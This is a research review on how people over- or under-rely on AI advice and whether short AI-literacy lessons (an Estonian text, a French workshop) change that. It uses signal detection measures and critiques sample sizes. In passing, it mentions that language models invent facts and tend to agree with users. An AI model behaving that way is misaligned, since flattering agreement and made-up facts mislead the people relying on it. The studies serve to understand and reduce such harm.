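# Teaching people about AI's limits: what training does to overreliance, and whether AI literacy lowers trust too far

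## Overreliance, underreliance and AI literacy: what the terms mean and how they are measured

*Overreliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations that a chatbot had made up. *Underreliance* is rejecting AI output that is right, as when a doctor overrules a correct AI diagnosis. People show *appropriate reliance* when they accept right output and reject wrong output.

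The usual remedy for overreliance is to teach people how AI systems work and where they fail, in the hope that they will accept fewer wrong answers. Researchers have tried teaching that ranges from a text that final-year school students in Estonia read in four minutes to twenty hours of training for physicians in Pakistan. The aim is to raise *AI literacy*, which is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, together with the skill to use and evaluate them. Such teaching might improve *discrimination*, the ability to tell right AI advice from wrong, or it might only produce *general caution*, a lower readiness to accept AI advice, right or wrong. To distinguish the two, researchers need to count both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

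### Reliance, trust and receptivity

Reliance is behaviour. Researchers record whether a person took the advice, and sort each decision by whether the advice was right. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis for Microsoft, set out the possibilities much like this:

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is right | appropriate reliance | underreliance |
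| AI output is wrong | overreliance | appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is measured as the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and underreliance as the share of right advice that a person rejects. Counting how often someone agrees with the AI measures neither, because a high rate of agreement can come from accepting good advice or bad advice. In their review of the field, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) excluded studies that measured only agreement, accuracy or changes of mind. Of 729 search results, 22 papers met their criteria, and even those 22 do not share a standard set of measures.

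Agreement with an AI's wrong answer is ambiguous too, because the person might have given the same answer alone. Many experiments therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. For this design, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) strictly defines overreliance as switching away from a correct initial answer after receiving wrong advice. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, nobody can tell from the result whether the person relied on the AI.

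Grading reliance by outcome can count a sensible decision as overreliance. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which a person is right 60% of the time at some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for an unsure person to accept the AI's answer, but on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, doing so counts as overreliance in the table above. Fok and Weld propose grading the strategy instead, so that accepting AI output is appropriate whenever a person can expect the AI to do better than they would. Most studies still grade outcomes, so their overreliance figures include some mistakes that a reasonable person would make.

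Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation. *Receptivity* is how much a person wants to use AI or have it do a task. Neither measures whether people accept wrong answers. A clerk who distrusts a system may follow it because the deadline is an hour away, and an enthusiast may check every line. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise note that people rely on systems for reasons other than trust, such as to save time, cut their workload or find out what a system can do. Studies of receptivity report that people who know less about AI are keener to use it, but this does not show that they accept more wrong answers.

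*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. It is one explanation of overreliance, but a person can overrely without it, for example by checking a wrong answer carefully, missing the error, and accepting the answer.

### Knowing how AI works and acting on it

Researchers measure AI literacy in two ways. *Objective literacy* is a person's score on a test with right answers, and *self-reported literacy* is a person's rating of their own AI literacy. People can overrate themselves, so a finding about one measure may not hold for the other.

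A high score of either kind does not ensure good decisions. Suppose a student has learned that a language model produces plausible text and sometimes invents facts. To avoid a wrong answer, she has to suspect that particular answer, check it, and then give it up even though it is convenient. Lessons about AI help her suspect the answer but do much less to help her check it, which takes time and either knowledge of the subject or a source to consult. When checking takes a lot of time and effort, someone who knows chatbots' faults well may still accept the answer, or may reject it unexamined, which is general caution. Passi and colleagues add that people often take fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, and then see even less reason to check.

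UC Irvine (2025), reporting on work by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, distinguishes a "calibration gap" from a "discrimination gap". People generally overestimate how accurate language models are, which is a failure of calibration. A lesson could correct that estimate completely without improving discrimination, the ability to pick out the wrong answers.

### How often people accept wrong answers

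Two numbers dominated press coverage in 2026, and both look different in the original papers. ETV Bharat's *Less Accurate, More Confident* (2026), for example, reports that people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. That figure comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), where it applies only to people who had chosen to open the chat.

In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Of these people, 238 could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) on each puzzle if they wished. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the intuitive wrong answer on the others, each time with a short rationale. When people opened the chat, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of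 the time. But the 238 opened it on only 52.8% of the puzzles where its answer would be wrong, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of those puzzles.

Even the 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Many people reach the same wrong answer unaided, and the study didn't record people's answers before they saw the advice, so some of those who "followed" it may have agreed with it already. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which is serious but far less than 80% suggests. People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77% on average compared with 65% for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

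Across their three experiments, with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave found that when participants opened the chat and its advice was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They count all of these cases as "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, but we can't tell from a followed answer how hard the person thought first. Trust did predict behaviour in the first experiment, where people one standard deviation higher in trust had about three and a half times the odds of following wrong advice.

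The other number is a fall in willingness to say "I don't know", from 44% to 3%, when AI advice was available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in all. Each person answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong, which it nearly always did.

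The share of questions on which people withheld an answer fell in all five experiments. The largest fall, from 44% to 3%, comes from a replication with 310 people in which anyone who asked for advice saw one of three stored wrong answers. In the other four experiments, with no money at stake, the share fell from 36% to 6%, from 17% to 1%, from 32% to 2% and from 35% to 1%. ETV Bharat also reports that accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, based on several experiments pooled together, and that confidence rose from 30% to 76%, based on the only experiment that asked about it. It presents all these figures as if they described the same people.

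Small payments for accuracy had a limited effect on people's readiness to answer when they had AI advice. In one experiment, people earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, and they saw a reminder of this with every question. Those with AI advice withheld an answer on 8% of questions, against 41% for those without AI. With the payments, people also asked for advice less often and got somewhat more answers right.

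Because the AI's advice was almost always wrong, the design makes it easy to see that people deferred to it but cannot measure how well they discriminated between right and wrong advice. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people how and when language models fail would lead them to answer "I don't know" again.

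In other settings, people often reject AI advice even when it is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When the AI was right and contradicted a person's own judgment, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it was wrong and contradicted a correct judgment, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases, so they accepted 20% of the wrong advice, compared with nearly 80% at Wharton. Part of the gap arises because Berger and colleagues look only at disagreements, while Shaw and Nave look at people who had chosen to consult the chatbot. A dermatologist with a diagnosis in mind is also in a different position from someone stuck on a puzzle. Neither figure is a general rate of overreliance.

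### Why a fall in overreliance is not enough

In an invented example, a person gets 100 answers from an AI system, 90 right and 10 wrong. Before any training, she accepts 81 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. She makes 85 correct decisions, because she accepts 81 right answers and rejects 4 wrong ones. Her overreliance is 60%, because she accepts 6 of the 10 wrong answers.

Suppose she then takes a course that makes her warier of every answer, and she now accepts only 4 of the wrong answers and 72 of the right ones. A study that measured only overreliance would report a success, because hers has dropped to 40%. But she makes 78 correct decisions, 7 fewer than before the course, because she rejects nine more right answers and only two more wrong ones.

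After a better course, she might accept 83 right answers and 3 wrong ones. Her overreliance would then be 30%, and she would make 90 correct decisions. To tell the two courses apart, a researcher has to know how many right answers she accepted, so the experiment has to include some.

When an AI system is usually right, however, blind acceptance is hard to beat on the total of correct decisions. Someone who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would make 90 correct decisions, as many as the graduate of the better course. The total also treats all mistakes as equal. If accepting a wrong answer does more than four and a half times the harm of rejecting a right one, as might happen with a drug dose, then the benefit of avoiding two errors outweighs the loss of nine good answers.

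How often the AI is wrong matters just as much. In the example, caution lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 20 percentage points and acceptance of right answers by 10, so it increases the number of correct decisions whenever the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the cautious person would make 70 correct decisions, up from 65. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and almost all the answers to the film questions were wrong. Experiments like these make caution look better than it would with a system that is right 90% of the time.

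### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, offers two measures that separate discrimination from caution and do not depend on the mix. The first is *sensitivity*, written d' and pronounced "d prime":

d' = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d' of zero, however trusting or suspicious she is, and d' rises as the two shares move further apart.

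The second measure is *response bias*, written c:

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

A value below zero means that a person tends to accept advice, and a value above zero that she tends to reject it. General caution raises c and leaves d' about where it was. For the invented case the figures come out as follows:

| | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions | d' | c |
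|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 85 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| General caution | 40% | 20% | 78 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Better discrimination | 30% | 8% | 90 | 1.94 | −0.45 |

In the cautious case, d' hardly changes. In the other case it nearly doubles, but c also rises a little, so even the good course has made her somewhat warier. Real training may well both improve people's ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect and make them more cautious.

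With only ten wrong answers, one decision shifts overreliance by ten percentage points, and a person who rejects all ten has a share of zero, for which z is infinite. Researchers adjust the shares slightly to avoid infinite values. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which studied the different task of telling AI teammates from human ones, adds half a response to each count and one to each total.

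The two measures help explain why some findings make people look stubborn and others make them look gullible. The Wharton follow rates of 92.7% for right advice and 79.8% for wrong advice give a d' of about 0.6 and a c of about −1.1. In the disagreements that Berger and colleagues analysed, people accepted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. These values are rough, since they pool people and rest on different kinds of cases. They suggest that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong in both settings, and that the large difference was in how readily they accepted advice. Berger and colleagues fitted a signal-detection model to their own data and similarly concluded that people discriminate too poorly between right and wrong advice and, on the whole, use too little of it.

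People can quickly get better at telling right advice from wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Among those who opened the chat, this group accepted right advice 92.2% of the time, compared with 87.6% in the control group, and wrong advice 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.0%. Discrimination, measured by d', was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3. General caution would have lowered both acceptance rates, so it cannot explain the difference.

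Nobody in that experiment had a lesson on how language models work. The pay and feedback also helped on a puzzle that everyone solved without the chatbot, where accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 42.4% in the control group. The most likely explanation is that people worked harder on the problems and so more often noticed when the chatbot was wrong. They still followed its wrong advice more than half the time.

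### Algorithm aversion

Showing people that AI makes mistakes can also drive them away from it. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms them. By contrast, Shaw and Nave cite 2019 work by Logg, Minson and Moore on "algorithm appreciation", in which people doing structured tasks frequently preferred an algorithm's judgment to a human's. The two findings are compatible, because people may think well of an algorithm until they first see it make a mistake.

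This result is awkward for teaching, because lessons on the limits of AI usually consist largely of AI mistakes, such as invented citations or wrong sums, and seeing mistakes sets off the aversion. Someone who gives up on a system altogether rejects its right answers along with its wrong ones, so overreliance falls to zero and underreliance rises to 100%. A milder version of the same reaction would look like the cautious case in the invented example. The risk is probably greatest when a lesson shows that AI fails but not which answers are likely to be wrong, because pupils can then apply the lesson only by accepting fewer answers of every kind.

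## A four-minute text for final-year school students in Estonia

In October 2024, 36 Estonian students in their last year of school solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT. Beforehand, 19 of them spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while the other 17 read only a short introduction to it. Puppart and Aru (2025) report the results in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. The students who read the longer text accepted slightly fewer of the wrong suggestions than the other group, but they rejected nearly twice as large a share of the right ones.

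The result suggests that the students would have done better without the lesson, but the sample is so small that the finding is best treated as a warning about what such lessons might do.

### What the students read and did

Both groups started with the same introduction, which described ChatGPT as a popular chatbot and listed its strengths, such as saving time on routine tasks. The control group read nothing else and took 0.9 minutes on average. The other group then read how ChatGPT works, by predicting the next word, and how to write clear prompts. A long section on limits covered mistakes in maths and logic, invented facts and social bias, with screenshots of real errors. In one, ChatGPT described the Estonian statesman Jaan Tõnisson as an Olympic wrestler. These students also read that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong and that its mistakes are hard to predict. The text ended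 with tips to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and check facts elsewhere.

The eight puzzles came from the Kangaroo maths contest and were set at a level for grades 7 and 8. Puppart and Aru gave GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, a number of these puzzles and kept four that it solved and four that it got wrong. They wanted wrong answers that looked sound at first but contained a mistake a careful reader should catch. In one puzzle about weighing five objects, ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, but 19 of the 36 students still accepted the answer.

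Each student saw a puzzle with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution and decided whether to use it. Anyone who declined could pick from four other answers. There was no time limit, and the only reward was a lottery for five bookshop vouchers, open to all participants however well they did.

Students could not type anything to ChatGPT during the test, so the text's advice on prompting and asking again could not help them. In *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele*, an undergraduate thesis on the same data, Puppart (2025) suggests that teaching could reduce overreliance by making people judge answers more critically, or by helping them write better prompts and so get fewer wrong answers. This experiment could detect only the first effect.

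### What changed

| | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance (wrong suggestions accepted) | 48.7% | 55.9% | .236 |
| Underreliance (right suggestions rejected) | 36.8% | 19.1% | .025 |
| Average time to decide | 94 seconds | 99 seconds | .56 |
| Confidence in the answer, from 1 to 5 | 3.58 | 3.67 | .40 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the text had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05, and only the rise in underreliance meets that standard.

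These percentages reflect a small number of decisions. The 19 students who read the full text saw a total of 76 right suggestions and rejected 28. At the control group's rate they would have rejected 14 or 15, so the effect on underreliance comes to about 13 decisions. They also accepted five or six fewer wrong suggestions than they would have at the control group's rate.

The change seems to reflect worse discrimination as well as general caution. Calculated from the group averages, discrimination (d') falls from about 0.7 to 0.4, and the response criterion (c) rises from about −0.5 to −0.15.

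Students who had the lesson took no longer than the others, though one would expect them to if it had made them check more carefully. Across both groups, students who took longer over the wrong suggestions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that overreliance comes from fast thinking. But students who took longer over the right suggestions also rejected more of those (a correlation of 0.35). So slower students rejected more advice in general, and it isn't clear that they judged it any better. They may even have taken longer because they doubted a suggestion and started working through the puzzle themselves. Alternatively, Puppart suggests, the puzzles with right suggestions were easy enough for stronger students to confirm the answer quickly.

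Students who rejected a wrong suggestion usually still answered incorrectly. They rejected one 69 times and then chose the right answer 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. In a puzzle about two inaccurate clocks, 18 students rejected ChatGPT's answer and only one of them found the correct answer. Outside an experiment, a student who doubts an answer can ask a teacher or look it up.

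Before the puzzles, students had rated how much better informed they felt after reading. Those who read the full text felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works (3.37 against 2.77) and how to use it wisely (3.42 against 2.77). For its limits and risks, the ratings were 2.95 and 2.77, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .577), although the limits took up a large part of the text. These ratings are a poor guide to what students learned. According to Puppart's thesis, 59% of the control group agreed that they were better informed about ChatGPT's limits, even though their introduction mentioned none. The study didn't test knowledge, so we don't know whether the text raised objective literacy.

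### When the extra caution would pay

Half the suggestions in this experiment were wrong, which favours caution. The students who read the full text still did worse than the control group. They rejected more of the wrong suggestions (51.3% against 44.1%) but accepted fewer of the right ones (63.2% against 80.9%). Averaging the two rates gives 57.2% appropriate reliance for these students and 62.5% for the control group.

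The same averages can be used to ask how often an AI system would have to be wrong before a change like this helped. Call the share of wrong answers e. The text lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 7.2 percentage points and raises rejection of right ones by 17.7, so the change in appropriate reliance, in percentage points, is

change = 7.2 × e − 17.7 × (1 − e)

This is zero when e is 17.7 / (17.7 + 7.2), or about 0.71. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the text helps on balance only when the AI is wrong more than about 71% of the time, and few people would keep using such a system.

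The costs are often unequal, though. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The text then breaks even when

k = (17.7 / 7.2) × (1 − e) / e

| Share of AI answers that are wrong | How many times worse accepting a wrong answer must be |
|---|---|
| 5% | 47 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 30% | 5.7 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 71% | 1 |

At a 10% error rate, the text would lead a person who gets 100 answers to avoid fewer than one wrong answer and reject about 16 more right ones. For that to be worthwhile, accepting a wrong answer would have to be about 22 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is believable for a drug dose but much harder to believe for homework, where a wrong answer loses a mark and rejecting a right one adds perhaps ten minutes of work.

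This calculation is illustrative, because the two averages behind it are so uncertain. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the change in overreliance that runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The interval for the rise in underreliance runs from about 2 points to 33. If the true effects were a 15-point fall in overreliance and a 5-point rise in underreliance, both of which lie inside those intervals, the text would do more good than harm whenever the AI was wrong more than 25% of the time. The calculation also assumes that students would react to the text in the same way whatever the error rate, but people who had seen ChatGPT get nine answers in ten right might well ignore the warnings.

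In ordinary coursework, the mix of right and wrong advice can differ greatly from that in the Estonian study. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT on quiz problems, counted 46 cases (14.6%) in which a student ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly, and 13 (4.1%) in which a student followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. These are counts, not error rates for each kind of suggestion, so they partly reflect how often ChatGPT was right. That matters for lesson planning because where most advice is right, most avoidable mistakes may come from ignoring it.

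### Problems with the experiment

The most obvious weakness is the small sample. With groups of 19 and 17, the study had a good chance of detecting only very large effects, of nearly a full standard deviation, so its failure to find a fall in overreliance is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. The "does not reduce" in the paper's title is stronger than the data allow. Puppart and Aru call for larger experiments, but they add that any effect on overreliance would probably not be large. The data don't support that either, because the confidence interval includes a 27-point fall. In a pilot with seven people, Puppart found overreliance of 25%, compared with 52.1% in the main sample, which gives some idea of how much such figures can vary.

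The p-value for overreliance also needs correcting before it can be compared with the one for underreliance. The published .236 is from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction the researcher predicted, and the thesis does state a directional prediction. The reported test statistic gives about .47 by the usual two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction. The .025 for underreliance is already two-sided. The fall in overreliance isn't significant by either test. A common correction for testing two main outcomes would lower the significance threshold from .05 to .025, which is almost exactly the p-value for the rise in underreliance.

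I would worry more about the exclusions.

Puppart and Aru excluded six of the 42 students who completed the questionnaire, five of them for spending less than 30 seconds on the full text. Those five were all in the full-text group, which lost about a fifth of its members, while the control group lost at most one. Hurried students probably accept more suggestions of every kind, since students who decided quickly in this sample did. Excluding them from only one group could make that group look more sceptical even if the text had no effect. The similar decision times in the two remaining groups are some evidence against this, but Puppart and Aru report no analysis that includes the five.

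The answer options cause a different problem. The researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the four options that followed a "no", to stop students from declining every suggestion and solving the puzzles alone. When ChatGPT was right, a student who declined could therefore no longer choose the right answer. In one puzzle, students had to work out how many ways a boy can pick two training days a week that are not consecutive. ChatGPT correctly answered 14. A student who wanted to work it out for herself would decline, arrive at 14, and find only 16, 12, 10 and 8 on offer. She would count as underreliant although she and ChatGPT agreed. The full text ended with a reminder that ChatGPT is no replacement for thinking, so its readers may have been especially inclined to decline because they wanted to solve the puzzle themselves, without distrusting ChatGPT's answer.

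That puzzle and one about a hidden lion account for 31 of the 41 rejections of correct advice. The main finding might have been quite different with two other puzzles.

As in Shaw and Nave's study, students did not answer the questions themselves before seeing the advice, and Puppart acknowledges that he measured no baseline. The missing baseline affects the overall rate of 52.1% more than the comparison between the groups, because students were randomly assigned to the texts.

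### Why the text might have had this effect

Puppart and Aru offer two explanations for the lack of a clear fall in overreliance. The text may have failed to raise AI literacy, as the flat ratings for knowledge of limits suggest, perhaps because students already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes. But they also note the higher ratings for knowledge of how ChatGPT works and how to use it. Puppart is more cautious about these ratings in the thesis. When all three are combined into one score, the difference between the groups just misses significance (p = .053), which Puppart takes as a sign that the text may not have taught enough.

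Their other explanation is that knowing more about AI doesn't directly change how people judge an answer. People avoid mental effort when they can, and ChatGPT offers a finished solution in a confident tone. Any benefit of literacy might come instead through habits such as better prompting, which the students had no chance to use.

Puppart and Aru find the rise in underreliance harder to explain. They think algorithm aversion fits poorly, even though the students had just looked at a series of ChatGPT's mistakes. They argue that students who had turned against ChatGPT in general should also have accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but overreliance did not fall significantly. In the thesis, Puppart had leaned towards algorithm aversion, suggesting that students picked up a rule of thumb along the lines of "if you don't know, don't trust".

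The thesis may have the better interpretation. Overreliance fell by 7 points, and underreliance rose by 10 points more than that, but this difference is smaller than the margin of error on either change. The students may have become less likely to accept correct and incorrect advice by the same amount, or they may have become worse at telling them apart. A sample of 36 students is too small to show which happened.

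The lesson could plausibly have caused general distrust. Students read that ChatGPT can fail at even simple maths and logic, and that its errors come without warning. All eight puzzles involved maths or logic, so students had reason to doubt every suggestion, but they had to follow the working line by line to find the four bad ones. They also had little reason to make that effort, since they received neither the pay nor the feedback that helped people tell good suggestions from bad in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also describe the tasks at which ChatGPT is reliable. That might prevent blanket distrust across different subjects, but within a set of similar puzzles, students would still have to find the errors themselves.

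An average can also hide opposite reactions. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found that a tutorial helped people who overestimated their own ability and may have hurt people who underestimated it. Puppart and Aru did not measure how good students thought they were at maths, and they had too few students for a comparison of subgroups to mean much.

### Earlier short texts that worked

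Two earlier experiments with short texts had better results. Puppart and Aru describe a 2023 preprint by Morrill and Noetel, *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI*, in which a five-minute text, hardly longer than the Estonian one, lowered both overreliance and underreliance, as one would hope.

The other is Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), about people's reliance on machine-learning models under "covariate shift", when the cases a model is given differ from those it was trained on. Puppart and Aru report that a short text cautioning people that the AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced overreliance. Chiang and Yin then studied lessons on machine learning for people without a technical background in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022).

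Unlike the Estonian text, the caution in the 2021 experiment names a condition under which the AI does worse, and this difference could matter a great deal. Someone who can tell whether a case is unfamiliar to the model knows when to be suspicious and can keep accepting advice on familiar cases. Nothing in the Estonian text would help a student tell which Kangaroo puzzles call for suspicion.

The AI was different too. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. In the thesis, Puppart explains that people who meet a made-up system are still forming a view of its competence, while most already have one about ChatGPT. Four minutes of reading could shape a first impression more easily than change a settled one. The participants also differed, since Morrill and Noetel studied university students rather than school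 students.

The experiments do not clearly conflict on overreliance, so these differences may not be needed to explain those results. The Estonian data are compatible with either a large fall in overreliance or no fall. The experiments do disagree on underreliance, which fell in Morrill and Noetel's experiment and rose in Estonia, but the Estonian rise comes from only about 13 decisions.

No one seems to have directly replicated the Estonian experiment as of October 2026. The closest later studies changed either the message or the amount of teaching. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested explicit warnings in a medical setting, and *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) used a two-hour workshop in a French school instead of a four-minute text.

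## A two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 in France

The Estonian students could only accept or reject ChatGPT's suggestion, but Olivier Clerc and colleagues at the French research institute Inria let younger pupils question a chatbot freely and taught some of them how to do it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compares 76 pupils at one middle school who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. The trained pupils were more likely to replace a poor prompt (the question or instruction typed into a chatbot). When they used a poor prompt, they were more likely to ask a follow-up question, and their final answers were slightly better. They rejected only a few more of the good prompts than the untrained pupils did.

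The pupils seem to have become better at judging when to trust the chatbot, with little of the general caution that the Estonian text may have produced. But the study is too small to establish that, and it mainly measured what pupils asked the chatbot, not whether they believed its wrong answers.

### What the workshop taught

The workshop began with how a language model produces text and how developers then shape its behaviour. Pupils learned that these models invent facts, reproduce biases and tend to agree with the user. They then criticised a chatbot's answers in groups.

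Pupils spent the rest of the workshop practising on topics that did not appear in the later test. They predicted what a prompt would produce, tested it, and revised the prompt based on the result. They learned a few general habits: giving the chatbot the context and any constraints, asking for a step-by-step explanation, following up with specific questions, and checking whether the answer is plausible and consistent.

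The first part covers much the same ground as the Estonian text. The practice adds a sign of trouble that the text lacked. A pupil can easily notice, even without knowing any science, that a prompt leaves out a detail printed on her worksheet.

### The six science problems

Two days later, the trained pupils spent 90 minutes on six science problems, working alone with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The untrained pupils did the same session. The problems were on paper, so nobody could paste them into the chat. Each problem came with one suggested prompt. Three of a pupil's six prompts contained the information the chatbot needed, and the other three left some of it out. The researchers did not tell pupils this.

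For each problem, pupils first decided whether to use the suggested prompt or write their own. They rated the chatbot's replies, asked further questions if they wished, and wrote a final answer in their own words. GPT-4o marked these answers as wrong, partly right or right. The researchers had first compared its marking with human raters' marking on about a tenth of the material.

The problems come from an earlier study, *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), in which 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 at four French schools worked on them with the older ChatGPT 3.5, without training. The pupils could hardly tell good prompts from poor ones. Their discrimination (d') was 0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. When pupils said a prompt was poor, they still used it 76% of the time. Only 14 pupils asked any follow-up questions, and they asked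 22 in total across 378 attempts at a problem. Pupils gave a good explanation in about half of the attempts, although the chatbot could help solve every problem if asked well.

Abdelghani and colleagues also report that pupils rated 71.4% of vague or shallow replies favourably, close to the share for good replies (75.9%). This may make pupils look more gullible than they were, because the researchers counted the middle of three ratings as favourable, although it described a reply as general or incomplete. A pupil who chose that rating for a vague reply had judged the reply correctly. A vague reply is also not necessarily wrong, so the figure does not measure overreliance.

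### What the trained pupils did differently

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% | .044 |
| Complete prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% | not significant |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% | below .001 |
| Discrimination between complete and incomplete prompts (d') | 0.53 | 0.28 | .150 |
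| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 | .040 |

Trained pupils accepted an average of about one and a half of the three incomplete prompts they saw, and untrained pupils accepted two. The difference in follow-up questions is much larger, but it covers only cases in which pupils had accepted an incomplete prompt, and the workshop reduced the number of those cases. Counting both responses together avoids this problem. Based on the published rates, trained pupils either replaced an incomplete prompt or asked a follow-up question about 79% of the time, compared with about 52% for untrained pupils.

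The gain in scores is small and less certain than the reported p-value of .040 suggests. Clerc and colleagues got that value by comparing the two groups' ranks. Comparing their averages instead, using the published means and standard deviations, gives a p-value of about .10 and a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 2.4. Trained pupils still averaged little more than half marks.

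### Selective doubt or general caution

Acceptance of incomplete prompts fell by 15 percentage points and acceptance of complete ones by 5, so the trained pupils seem to have become more sceptical mostly when they had good reason to.

The difference between 15 and 5 could be due to chance, though. The fall for incomplete prompts is significant and the fall for complete prompts isn't, but this does not show that the two falls differ from each other. A test of the interaction, which checks whether the workshop's effect depended on the type of prompt, gave a p-value of .224. Trained pupils also had a higher average d', meaning they discriminated better, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

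There are also signs of some general caution. Trained pupils accepted fewer prompts overall (p = .018). Calculated from the group rates, c, the measure of caution, rises from about −0.62 to −0.35. Clerc and colleagues report no difference in response bias (p = .746), but they used another measure, β, which depends on discrimination as well as on caution:

β = exp(c × d')

Calculated from the group rates, β is about 0.8 for both trained and untrained pupils, because the rise in d' cancels out the change in c. The workshop could therefore have made pupils more cautious even though β didn't differ between the groups.

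The follow-up questions are better evidence of selective doubt. Trained pupils asked many more of them after incomplete prompts, but the groups did not differ after complete prompts. If the training had made pupils suspicious of chatbots in general, or taught them to ask a second question every time, they would have asked more in both cases.

The pupils' ratings of the chatbot's replies are consistent with this. Trained pupils' judgements of whether a reply was correct depended more on whether the prompt had been complete (p = .012 for the interaction), which Clerc and colleagues interpret as more accurate judgement. This is the study's closest measure of reliance on answers. But the dependence could be stronger because pupils trusted good replies more, trusted bad ones less, or both, and only less trust in bad replies would reduce overreliance.

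Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly helped pupils act on their doubts, and did less to help them notice a poor prompt. Among trained pupils, those who were better at telling good prompts from poor ones also scored higher, but there was no reliable link among untrained pupils. The difference between these two links just missed significance (p = .072), so this explanation remains a plausible guess. The earlier study gives it some support, since pupils there kept using prompts they had called poor themselves. If the explanation is right, testing whether pupils can recognise a bad prompt would miss much of the workshop's effect.

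### Why untrained pupils lost marks by replacing good prompts

On problems with a complete prompt, pupils who had not attended the workshop scored 4.3 points lower when they doubted the prompt and replaced it than when they used it, while trained pupils scored 1.6 points higher when they replaced it. The difference between the groups was significant (p = .009).

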